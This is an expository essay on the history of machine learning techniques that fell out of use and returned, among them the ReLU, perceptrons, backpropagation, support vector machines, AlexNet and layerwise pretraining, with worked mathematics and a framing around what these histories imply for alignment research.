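# Why machine learning techniques are abandoned and return in new form, and what this implies for alignment research

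## What counts as a technique being abandoned and returning

Machine learning is the practice of building programs by fitting them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. Its methods change quickly, and some have gone out of use for years and then come back. Greedy layerwise pretraining, which trains a network one layer at a time before training on the main task, made deep networks practical in 2006 but was unnecessary for most image and speech work a decade later. Today's language models nonetheless start with a long pretraining phase of a different kind. Such histories matter to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They have to choose now which methods to develop for systems that do not exist yet, and a method that looks abandoned or dominant today may not stay that way.

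A technique is a repeatable procedure for building, training or checking a model. It counts as abandoned when the leading systems and most new papers in an area stop using it, whether or not anyone has shown that it fails. It counts as returning when the principle behind it comes back into wide use, even if the procedure has changed.

### How neural networks learn

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, called the activation function. Training changes the weights. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in the review *Deep Learning*, put the number of weights in a typical system at hundreds of millions. Large language models now have many billions. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers,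 and a network with several of them is called deep.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. In supervised learning, people supply the desired outputs. For example, a photograph might come with the label "dog", and the loss falls as the network's score for "dog" rises above its other scores. Gradient descent determines whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Each step uses a small batch of examples, and the steps continue until the loss stops falling. Backpropagation efficiently calculates how each weight affects the loss by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output layer, reusing the results from each layer in the calculation for the one before it. Researchers then evaluate the network on a test set of examples that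 weren't used in training.

Labels are expensive, and some tasks have no single correct answer to use as a label. Self-supervised learning takes its targets from the data itself, for instance by hiding the next word of a sentence and training the network to predict it. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge body of text with self-supervised learning. They then fine-tune it, which means training the same network further for its intended use, often with reinforcement learning.

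A network that processes text or speech has to relate distant parts of a sequence. A recurrent network reads the sequence one step at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Attention lets each position draw directly on the others, using learned weightings of their relevance. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no recurrence and consists mainly of attention layers and feedforward layers, which process each position separately.

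Alignment techniques use the same machinery. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first. Other techniques check a model instead of training it. For example, a linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property such as deception from a network's internal activity.

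### Four levels and four outcomes

Whether pretraining "came back" depends on what "pretraining" means. We can describe any technique at four levels. The problem is the difficulty it addresses, such as a shortage of labelled examples. The principle is the general idea for dealing with that difficulty, which here is to let the network learn from unlabelled data first. The procedure is the exact recipe, which in 2006 meant training one layer at a time to reconstruct or model the activity of the layer below. The implementation is a particular version of the recipe, with its code, hardware, settings and surrounding network. The principle of pretraining returned, but the layer-by-layer procedure did not. Someone who predicted in 2008 that learning from unlabelled data would succeed would have been right after a long wait, but wrong if they had expected layer-by-layer training to be the method.

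A technique can "return" in four different ways. It can return nearly unchanged, with the same procedure and at most a new implementation. It can return with a new procedure, as pretraining did. It can return in a different role, when people use an old procedure to solve a problem its earlier users did not have. Or researchers can rediscover it without knowing the earlier work. LeCun and colleagues wrote that several groups found backpropagation independently during the 1970s and 1980s. A rediscovery is weak evidence that old papers are worth searching for ideas, since the later inventors did not need them, but it does suggest that the idea was a good answer to a problem many people faced.

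The boundaries are not sharp. A technique may return with the same formula while everything around it has changed. Whether it counts as the same technique or a new form of it then depends on whether one cares about the formula or about how it is used.

### The rectified linear unit

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a small component of neural networks, is one example. It is the activation function f(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

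*Visual Feature Extraction by a Multilayered Network of Analog Threshold Elements* (Fukushima, 1969) described a layered network meant as a first step towards a machine that reads handwriting. Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, modelled the network on the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Its elements responded to features such as dots, the ends of lines and line segments at a particular orientation. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) credits Fukushima with introducing the ReLU, although the mathematician Alston Householder had used the same function in 1941 in a theory of nerve fibres. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) defined the function as x if x is at least zero and 0 otherwise, which is the form programmers use now. The cells' outputs represented the firing rates of neurons, which cannot be negative.

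Fukushima noted in 1975 that the feature-extracting model of 1970 and 1971 had fixed connections. The neocognitron learned without backpropagation or labels, by strengthening the inputs to the cells that responded most strongly to each pattern.

Over the following decades, most people who trained networks by backpropagation chose a smooth S-shaped function, either the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), or the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. Researchers kept using the rectifier in models of the brain. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio observed in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011) that most earlier studies using it concerned recurrent networks. Strictly speaking, the rectifier was neglected rather than abandoned, since it had never been the standard choice.

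The rectifier entered deep learning around 2010 by more than one route. Kevin Jarrett and colleagues had found in 2009 that rectification improved convolutional networks, a design for images. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, arrived at it from the theory of Boltzmann machines, the building blocks of one form of layerwise pretraining. The units in those machines were either on or off. Nair and Hinton replaced each unit with infinitely many copies that shared the same weights but had thresholds higher by 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. If x is the input to the original unit, the expected number of copies switched on is very close to log(1 + e^x), a smooth curve that is near zero when x is very negative and close to a straight line when x is large. A rectifier with some added noise approximates the number of copies switched on and takes little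 computation.

They compared the two kinds of unit on cluttered photographs of toys. With two hidden layers and no pretraining, the test error was 17.6% for rectified units and 23.6% for binary units. Pretraining both layers lowered these to 15.2% and 18.8%. Rectified units therefore first proved useful in layerwise pretraining, which they later helped to make unnecessary.

Glorot and colleagues came to rectifiers through neuroscience instead. Yoshua Bengio, in an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), recalled that one student in the group was working with neuroscientists, and that the group decided to try rectifiers because they were more biologically plausible. Fukushima had a similar motive, but the usual explanation of why rectifiers help concerns gradients. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the activation function once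 per layer. The slope of the logistic sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so across ten layers this factor alone cuts the signal to less than a millionth, and the early layers hardly learn. The slope of the ReLU is exactly 1 wherever the unit is active. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, says the function's major advantage is that it reduces this "vanishing gradient" problem.

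An inactive rectifier has a slope of zero and passes no signal back, so Glorot and colleagues tested whether a smoother function might train better. They replaced the rectifier with softplus, log(1 + e^x), which never quite reaches zero. Without pretraining, softplus and tanh both did worse than the rectifier on all four of their image datasets. On photographs of toys, the errors were 16.4% for the rectifier, 17.7% for softplus and 19.3% for tanh. In 2015, LeCun and colleagues called the rectifier, or ReLU, the most popular non-linear function in the field.

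Language models then moved away from the ReLU. Early transformers used either ReLU or GELU, a smoother variant. According to *Prox* (2026), gated units have since largely replaced both, and the most widely adopted is SwiGLU, which passes one copy of the signal through a smooth curve and multiplies it by another copy. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes the benefits of the smoother functions as "minor but consistent", and *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) cites work in which switching back to ReLU reduced performance very little. This episode fits the definition of abandonment much better than the decades before 2010 do. A slightly better option was enough for researchers to drop the ReLU, without anyone having to show that it failed.

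Some developers have now returned to the ReLU because it outputs exact zeros, which had previously been a side benefit. A unit that outputs zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so a program can in principle skip the arithmetic or avoid storing the value. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* brings back the ReLU and penalizes large activations to push more of them to zero. Glorot and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in 2011 and found that a digit classifier kept its accuracy until around 85% of its activations were zero. The squared ReLU has seen the most practical use. *BitSparse* (2026), which presents a compact way to store activations during training, reports that the Nemotron family of language models uses it and that about 92% of the activations in one model's feedforward layers are zero.

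It is unclear whether this will become a full return. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU in a variant of the transformer with up to 30 billion weights. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, but its training loss was lower by a margin that grew with model size and reached 1%. The paper recommends SwiGLU as the default for that variant.

| Level | Fukushima, 1969–1980 | Deep networks, 2010–2011 | Sparse language models, 2026 |
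|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Recognising patterns as the visual system does | Training networks with many layers | Cutting memory and computation |
| Principle | A unit stays silent below a threshold | The same | The same |
| Procedure | max(0, x) | max(0, x) | max(0, x) or its square |
| Implementation | Simulated visual system with fixed or self-organised connections | Networks trained by backpropagation, with or without pretraining | Transformers, with code that exploits zeros |

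The ReLU's return in the deep learning of 2010 is the standard example of a technique coming back nearly unchanged. This is fair as a description of the formula, but the problem it was used to solve had changed. Its use in the language models of 2026 is a clearer case of a return in a different role. Pretraining, by contrast, kept its principle but lost its original procedure.

### What each kind of evidence can show

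Histories give the sequence of events. Dated papers show that the rectifier was in use four decades before it became standard, so it was not adopted as soon as someone thought of it. They cannot show that it caused the success of deep networks after 2010, because larger labelled datasets and faster processors arrived in the same years. Release dates can also mislead. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kvukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016), which examines doubts about the value of pretraining, was written in November 2011 but left unpublished until 2016, so sorting by release date would place it about five years too late.

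Establishing causes requires experiments that change one thing and hold the rest fixed, as Glorot and colleagues did with their three activation functions. An April 2026 revision of *Deep Learning using Rectified Linear Units (ReLU)* (Agarap, 2018) added a similar comparison with ten randomised trials. The sigmoid did no better than chance in deep image networks, while tanh trained stably and beat the ReLU at reconstructing images. So a good part of the ReLU's reputation comes from comparison with the sigmoid in particular. An experiment is also evidence only about the conditions it tested. The networks of 2011 had two or three hidden layers, and nothing in their results indicates a 1% gap that opens up at 30 billion weights.

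Unlike an experiment alone, theory supplies mechanisms, such as the shrinking product of slopes, that explain why a result might hold in other settings. But a plausible mechanism can suggest the wrong conclusion, as the worry about inactive units did, and it rarely predicts how large an effect will be.

Counts of papers, citations or systems measure how common a technique is and how often abandoned techniques return, but they are only as good as the records behind them. Agarap revised a 2018 paper partly because recent papers had wrongly credited it with inventing the ReLU, so a citation count would date the function about half a century too late. Collections of comeback stories have a worse defect, survivorship bias. Techniques that vanished for good are seldom documented, and without them nobody can work out what share of abandoned techniques returns.

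## Neural networks from the perceptron to 2012

Neural networks have fallen out of favour twice, for different reasons. Most researchers left them in the late 1960s and came back in the mid-1980s, then many left again in the 1990s and returned around 2012. In the 1960s nobody had a good method for training a network with hidden layers. By the 1990s such a method was well known, but a rival technique gave results about as good with less trouble.

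### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted to explain how a brain stores information and uses it to recognise things. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) proposed a network that learned from examples, and Rosenblatt (1962) still called it "first and foremost a brain model". The hardware version, the Mark I, took input from a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors. According to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), it had 512 "association units", each with fixed connections to at most 40 sensors, and eight output units. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the outputs.

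An output unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a threshold θ gives y = 1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and y = 0 otherwise. If the correct answer is t, the update rule after each example is

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(t − y)xᵢ and θ ← θ − η(t − y),

where η is a small step size. Nothing changes when the answer is right. If the unit gave 0 and should have given 1, the rule raises the weights of the active inputs and lowers the threshold, so the unit is more likely to give 1 next time. Rosenblatt's group proved that if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, the rule reaches such a setting after a finite number of corrections.

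For some tasks no such setting exists. The simplest is exclusive-or, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- inputs (0, 0), output 0: 0 ≤ θ
- inputs (1, 0), output 1: w₁ > θ
- inputs (0, 1), output 1: w₂ > θ
- inputs (1, 1), output 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding w₁ > θ to w₂ > θ gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is zero or more, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, so no choice of weights works.

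One hidden unit solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are 1, and it then sends −2 to an output unit that also receives both inputs directly and has a threshold of 0.5. The output unit receives 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (1, 0) or (0, 1), and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for (1, 1). Researchers knew this by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or in a review to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and noted that extra layers would remove them. But the update rule needs a correct answer t for every unit it trains, and the examples supply one only for the outputs. Rosenblatt's 1962 list of open problems included finding an efficient way to train the earlier connections.

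### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both trained as mathematicians, ran a rival programme at MIT. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they analysed machines with one layer of adjustable weights. They limited how much of the image each association unit could receive, since a unit that received the whole image could compute the answer itself. The "order" of a perceptron is the largest number of image points that any one of its association units depends on.

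Some tasks that sound hard, such as testing whether a figure is convex, have a low order. Units that look at three points each are enough for this test, because a figure fails to be convex if a point outside it lies on the line between two points inside it. Deciding whether the number of black points is odd or even (parity) requires at least one unit that looks at every point. Deciding whether a figure is in one piece requires units that look at many hundreds of points on a 100-by-100 grid, and the number grows with the grid.

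Their proof for units confined to small circles takes only a few lines. It uses a long figure in two pieces, drawn so that altering either end joins the pieces, but altering both leaves two pieces again. If the perceptron classifies the first three figures correctly, each single alteration must raise the weighted sum from below the threshold to above it. Because no unit's circle covers both ends, making both alterations adds both increases, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected. This is the same argument as for exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

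In the book, Minsky and Papert also objected that a guarantee of eventually learning a task means little without knowing how long it will take, since a machine with finitely many settings could find a correct one by trying them all. They showed that for some geometric tasks, the training time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the image.

None of these theorems covered networks with several trainable layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to such networks was "sterile", and they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject this. O'Toole (2026), in *Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls their judgement "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". It was a bad forecast, but they labelled it as a guess, and the theorems are still true.

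David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied to Minsky and Papert in 1970 that people cannot see parity either, since nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. He also objected that they had treated the simple perceptron as the finished structure, when Rosenblatt's group saw it as a first step. But Block had no method for training the more complex machines and could only call their potential "mostly unexplored".

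### Why researchers left

A common account blames the book *Perceptrons* for the decline of neural network research. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* says the book "caused most researchers to neglect the field". The article also says that a one-layer perceptron cannot compute "x OR y", which is wrong, since it can compute ordinary OR but not exclusive OR.

The dates don't fit this account very well, because two groups had turned away from neural networks before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had built its own trainable networks but largely given them up by about 1966. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general rule for training more than one layer. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) met the same obstacle and ran short of money. It turned to symbolic AI, which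 represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by explicit rules, and built a mobile robot called Shakey.

Rosenblatt was also short of money. His main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, typically gave grants of $40,000 to $50,000, according to Marvin Denicoff, who worked there. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), also part of the US Defense Department, could give millions, but Rosenblatt had failed to win that much "well before" 1969. Congress then required military research to show a direct military use, and a Cornell colleague recalled that Rosenblatt's remaining money "melted like summer snow". Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

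*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the theorems did not by themselves settle the dispute over neural networks. Symbolic AI had by then become an established field with its own funding and authority, and this led researchers to read the theorems as proof that the whole approach had failed. On this view, the 1980s revival confirms that another reading had been possible. Olazaran's earlier thesis starts from a school of sociology which holds that evidence alone never ends a scientific dispute, so a social explanation was likely from the outset.

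The interviews also suggest that the early groups left because they had no efficient way to train multilayer networks, which is probably the better explanation. Olazaran conducted many of the interviews in 1989, when backpropagation had just become famous, and that may have made the lack of a training method seem more important in hindsight. But Nils Nilsson of SRI had written in 1965 that no efficient method was known, and Rosenblatt had said much the same in 1962.

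Minsky and Papert's book still played some part in the decline of neural network research. Their criticisms circulated for years before they appeared in print, and Minsky had been a consultant to the SRI group. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted to "some hostility" and to wanting to stop funding and effort from being wasted on neural networks. The book discouraged new researchers from entering the field more than it drove out existing ones. Research continued on a small scale, particularly in Europe and in Japan, where Fukushima built the neocognitron.

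Hardware is the weakest explanation of this first decline. Computers were too small and slow for large networks, and Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a larger perceptron would have been pointless. But these limits did not stop anyone from discovering how to train small networks. Papert pointed out that the demonstrations behind the 1980s revival ran on small computers and could have run in 1970 "with ease". In one of them, a network learned exclusive-or in 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle.

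In 1959, Widrow and Marcian Hoff devised a learning rule that adjusts weights in proportion to the error. Engineers outside neural network research used it in adaptive antennas, and later to cancel echoes on telephone lines and correct distortion in modems. By the 1980s, even cheap modems contained what Widrow called a neural network with one neuron. The technique had stayed in use through the 1970s, although a count of neural network papers from that decade would have suggested it was dead.

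### Backpropagation

The missing method was available from 1970, in a thesis unrelated to neural networks. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, wanted to know how rounding errors build up in a long calculation, and worked out how to calculate the effect of every intermediate step on the final result in a single backward pass. Control engineers had used similar backward calculations in the 1960s to plan the paths of rockets and other systems.

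Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, saw the connection to neural networks in the early 1970s. The units of the time switched abruptly from 0 to 1, so their slope was zero almost everywhere and a small change in a weight usually had no effect on the output. Werbos proposed units whose output varied smoothly. The error signal δ for a hidden unit j is then

δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) Σₖ wⱼₖ δₖ,

where aⱼ is the unit's total input, f′ is the slope of its activation function, and the sum runs over the units k that it feeds, each with its own error signal δₖ and connecting weight wⱼₖ. For an output unit, δ comes directly from the difference between the actual and desired outputs. Multiplying δⱼ by the activity of any input to unit j gives the slope of the loss for that connection. So hidden units no longer need a correct answer of their own.

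Werbos told Olazaran that Minsky looked at these ideas in 1970 or 1971 and said they were not promising. Werbos's 1974 thesis applied the method to forecasting instead. His account is one person's memory of a conversation, but it is the most direct evidence that the perceptron dispute delayed the solution. Papert, by contrast, told Olazaran that everyone already knew about "hill-climbing", the general idea of improving a system by small steps. That is true of the general idea, but Widrow and Nilsson knew it and still could not train a second layer.

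In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the version of backpropagation that caught on. They trained a small network on two family trees and found that its hidden units had come to represent useful facts, such as a person's generation, that nobody had supplied as inputs. The algorithm already existed, but they added evidence that it made hidden layers learn useful features, at a time when symbolic AI was struggling with speech and vision. Papert objected, fairly in 1988, that all the examples were toys and that no theory guaranteed they would scale up.

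### Support vector machines and the second decline

Neural networks were fashionable for less than a decade. In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik, at Bell Labs, introduced the modern form of the support vector machine (SVM). Like a perceptron, an SVM separates two classes with a flat boundary, but it chooses the boundary with the widest gap on either side. If each example xᵢ has a label tᵢ of +1 or −1, training finds the weights w and offset b that minimise ½‖w‖² subject to tᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example. The gap is 2/‖w‖ wide, so smaller weights mean a wider gap. In 1995 Corinna Cortes and Vapnik extended the method to classes that overlap.

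A flat boundary still can't separate exclusive-or from x₁ and x₂ alone, but it can if the machine also receives the product x₁x₂. The rule x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ > 0.5 then gives the right answer in all four cases, with the product taking the place of the hidden unit. An SVM uses a formula called a kernel to get the effect of a great many such features without computing them one by one. The user chooses the kernel, whereas a neural network learns its hidden features.

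Support vector machines (SVMs) had advantages on the datasets of the 1990s, which often had only thousands of examples. An SVM's training problem is convex, so it has no local minima worse than the best solution, and two people with the same data and settings get the same answer. Neural networks gave different results from different starting weights and had many more settings to adjust. Theory also linked the SVM's wide gap between classes to accuracy on new examples. LeCun and colleagues recalled that most researchers expected gradient descent to get trapped in poor solutions when training neural networks, a fear that later proved largely unfounded for large ones.

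Convolutional networks were in heavy commercial use throughout the years when most machine learning researchers ignored them, and accuracy alone does not explain why they were ignored. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues compared many methods on images of handwritten digits. Their convolutional network, LeNet-5, and the best SVM variant each misread about 0.8% of the test images. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so it needs far fewer weights than a fully connected network and can recognise a stroke wherever it occurs. LeNet-5 had about 60,000 weights and ran quickly, which suited banks with millions of cheques to process. By the end of the 1990s, according to LeCun and colleagues, a system of this kind was reading over 10% of all cheques in the United States.

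Deep belief networks, which learned one layer at a time, revived specialists' interest in neural networks in 2006. Most computer vision researchers were not persuaded until 2012.

### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group began to publish in 2009. In its annual contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made a "top-5" error when the correct category was not among its five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a network now known as AlexNet, which they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights, about a thousand times as many weights as LeNet-5.

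Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million images. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics processors with 3 gigabytes of memory each. On the test data from the 2010 contest, the network's top-5 error was 17.0%, against 25.7% for the best earlier method, and its first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time. The abstract on the conference website gives slightly higher error rates, 18.9% and 39.7%. In the 2012 contest, their entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on a larger set of ImageNet photographs. A single network without that extra training had an error of 18.2%, which would still have won.

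Much of the design was old:

| Part of AlexNet | Origin |
|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | The neocognitron, 1980; trained by backpropagation from the late 1980s |
| Backpropagation | 1970, and widely known from 1986 |
| Rectified linear units | 1969 or earlier; adopted in deep networks around 2010 |
| Training on graphics processors | Mid-2000s |
| A million labelled photographs | ImageNet, from 2009 |
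| Dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit memorisation | 2012 |

So the principle and most of the procedure date from the 1980s, but the data and hardware are newer. Rectified units and dropout also mattered. In a smaller test, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than one with tanh units, and they reported that the large network overfitted badly without dropout. But neither technique would have been much use with the computers and datasets of 1989.

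Hardware is therefore a much more plausible explanation here than in the 1960s. Later writers have used the term "hardware lottery" for the way available machines favour some ideas over others. Large datasets also removed one of the SVM's advantages, since training time for a standard kernel SVM grows at least as fast as the square of the number of examples. The contest result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the data and how much from the processors, because AlexNet needed both. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected faster processors and bigger datasets to be enough to improve their results further.

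## Layer-by-layer pretraining, its replacement and the return of pretraining

Until 2006, few researchers trained networks with more than two hidden layers, because deeper ones usually did no better and often did worse. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2006), remarked that the literature seldom mentioned this because it was a negative result. They suspected that gradient descent from random starting weights got stuck near poor solutions. Hinton, Osindero and Teh, in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), had just proposed finding better starting weights by training the network one layer at a time on unlabeled data.

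### The 2006 algorithm

The building block is the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). It has a layer of visible units v, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units h. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer do not connect to each other, hence "restricted". Each unit is either 0 or 1, and every joint state of the machine has an energy

E(v, h) = −Σₖ cₖvₖ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σⱼₖ Wⱼₖvₖhⱼ,

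where W contains the connection weights, and c and b contain the biases, which make individual units more or less likely to be on. The probability of a state is e^(−E)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all possible states. Low energy therefore means high probability. A positive weight between a pixel and a hidden unit lowers the energy when both are on, which makes that combination more likely.

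An RBM is trained to assign high probability to real images. Given an image, hidden unit j turns on with probability σ(bⱼ + Σₖ Wⱼₖvₖ), where σ is the logistic sigmoid. A sigmoid unit in an ordinary network computes the same formula, so the trained RBM's weights can be copied directly into such a network.

To improve a weight, training needs to compare two averages. The first is how often pixel k and hidden unit j are on together when the image comes from the data. The second is how often they are on together under the machine's own probabilities. The second average is the hard one. An image of 28 by 28 pixels and 500 hidden units have 2^1284 joint states between them, far too many to add up. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton published in 2002, replaces the second average with a single quick reconstruction. Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring Strategies for Training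 Deep Neural Networks*, set out one step of it as follows:

1. Take a training image v and compute the probability pⱼ that each hidden unit is on.
2. Draw a 0 or 1 for each hidden unit from those probabilities.
3. Use these hidden states to draw a reconstructed image v′.
4. Compute the probability qⱼ of each hidden unit given v′.
5. Change each weight by Wⱼₖ ← Wⱼₖ + ε(pⱼvₖ − qⱼv′ₖ), where ε is a small step size, and adjust the biases similarly.

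Suppose a pixel is on in the image and pⱼ is 0.8, but the pixel is off in the reconstruction. The weight then rises by 0.8ε, so the hidden unit will do more to turn that pixel on next time. If the pixel is on in both the image and the reconstruction, and the hidden unit's probability is still 0.8, the weight doesn't change.

When the first RBM is good enough, its weights are frozen for the rest of pretraining. The hidden probabilities it produces for each training image become the data for a second RBM, whose hidden probabilities are used to train a third in the same way. Larochelle and colleagues used 500, 500 and 2,000 hidden units in the three RBMs. They then added an output layer with random weights and trained the whole network by backpropagation. This last stage, called fine-tuning, is the only one that uses labels. The method is "greedy" because each layer is trained to model the layer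 below, regardless of how this affects later layers.

Hinton and colleagues had first used the stack to build a model that could generate images of digits together with their labels, and they fine-tuned it with a different algorithm. They also proved that adding a layer improves a lower bound on the probability of the data if all layers have the same size. Most practical networks had layers of different sizes, so the proof did not cover them.

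### Autoencoders and earlier versions

The Boltzmann machine turned out to be replaceable. Bengio and colleagues got similar results by stacking autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input into a code and then reconstruct it. For an input x, the code is h = σ(b + Wx) and the reconstruction is x̂ = σ(c + Wᵀh). Training minimises

−Σₖ [xₖ log x̂ₖ + (1 − xₖ) log(1 − x̂ₖ)],

which is smallest when x̂ equals x. Larochelle and colleagues already called this "self-supervised", since the target is the input itself. An autoencoder with enough hidden units can cheat by copying its input. Using the same weights W in both directions makes this harder. In 2008, Pascal Vincent and colleagues found a better remedy, which was to corrupt part of the input and train the network to restore the original. Their denoising autoencoder is the closest relative in this family to the methods of today.

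Networks had also been built in stages before 2006. Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere's cascade-correlation, from 1990, started with no hidden units. It trained the output weights until the error stopped falling, then trained one new hidden unit to track the remaining error as closely as possible, froze that unit's incoming weights and connected it to the outputs. Each later unit also received the activity of the earlier ones. Every stage needed labels. Larochelle and colleagues wrote that such methods could learn very hard artificial problems but commonly overfitted on ordinary ones. They thought a layer trained to be useful immediately might discard information that later layers would need.

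Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 history compressor was a stack of recurrent networks that needed no labels. The lowest network learned to predict the next item in a sequence and passed only the items it failed to predict to the network above. That network therefore read a shorter sequence and could relate events that were further apart. The history compressor's objective is closer to a modern language model's than any objective in the 2006 papers.

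### What replaced it

Layerwise pretraining gave gradient descent a workable starting point. It also reduced overfitting, because fine-tuning tended to stay near the weights that pretraining had found. Other techniques replaced it for both purposes within a few years.

Much of the trouble with the starting point came from the rule people used to pick random weights. For a unit that adds up k weighted inputs, the common rule drew each weight uniformly between −1/√k and 1/√k. A uniform distribution of width w has variance w²/12, and here w is 2/√k, so each weight has variance 4/(12k) = 1/(3k). If the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance s, each weighted input has variance s/(3k), and the sum of all k has variance s/3. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line with slope 1, so its output nearly equals this small sum.

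Each layer therefore cuts the variance of the signal to a third. After five layers, the variance is (1/3)⁵ = 1/243 of its original value, and the typical size of the signal is about a sixteenth of what it was. If the layers are equally wide, the error signal shrinks at the same rate on its way back.

Larochelle and colleagues drew their starting weights in nearly this way, taking k as the size of the larger of the two layers. They also used logistic units, whose slope of at most 1/4 cuts the variance by a further factor of at least 16. In the networks they trained without pretraining, the variance of the signal therefore fell by a factor of at least 48 per layer at the start of training. Part of pretraining's advantage may have come from the poor start of the networks trained without it.

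In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio worked out what variance the initial weights should have. To keep the forward signal constant, a layer with n inputs per unit needs weights of variance 1/n, because n × 1/n = 1. To keep the backward signal constant, it needs 1/m, where m is the number of units in the layer. Both conditions hold only if n equals m, so they compromised on 2/(n + m) and drew weights uniformly between ±√(6/(n + m)). When layers are the same size, each one multiplies the signal's variance by 1 instead of 1/3, so the signal is as strong after five layers as at the start.

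Rectified linear units need another correction. They set negative sums to zero, so if the sums are spread evenly around zero, the mean square of the output is half that of the input. Under Glorot and Bengio's rule, the mean square would then halve at every layer and fall to about a billionth of its original value after 30 layers. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues doubled the variance of the initial weights to 2/n to compensate. Their 30-layer network learned with the new rule and stalled with the old one, while a 22-layer network could learn with either. These derivations apply only at the start of training, because the weights stop being random once learning begins.

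In 2014, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman of Oxford could not train the deepest of their well-known image networks from scratch, so they first trained a shallower one and used its layers to initialize the deeper ones. They later added that Glorot and Bengio's initialization rule would have made this pretraining unnecessary.

Better initialisation was only part of the explanation. Hinton and Salakhutdinov had written in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (2006) that gradient descent worked well on deep autoencoders only if the starting weights were close to a good solution. In 2010, James Martens trained such networks from random weights with an optimiser that used the curvature of the loss, and got better results than theirs. AlexNet (2012) relied on rectified units, dropout, a large labelled dataset and graphics processors, and used neither layerwise pretraining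 nor Glorot and Bengio's initialisation rule.

Batch normalisation and residual connections often appear in this list too, but they came too late to have caused the change in image recognition. Batch normalisation, from early 2015, rescales each unit's input to mean zero and variance one over each batch of examples, then applies a learned scale and offset. This keeps the signal at a sensible size throughout training, not only at the start. Residual connections, from the end of 2015, add a layer's input to its output, so that a block computes x + F(x). The block's slope is 1 + F′(x), and the 1 gives the error signal a direct path back through the network. Kaiming He and colleagues used residual connections to train a network with 152 layers. By then most image researchers had already dropped layerwise pretraining, and these two techniques removed any reason to go back to it.

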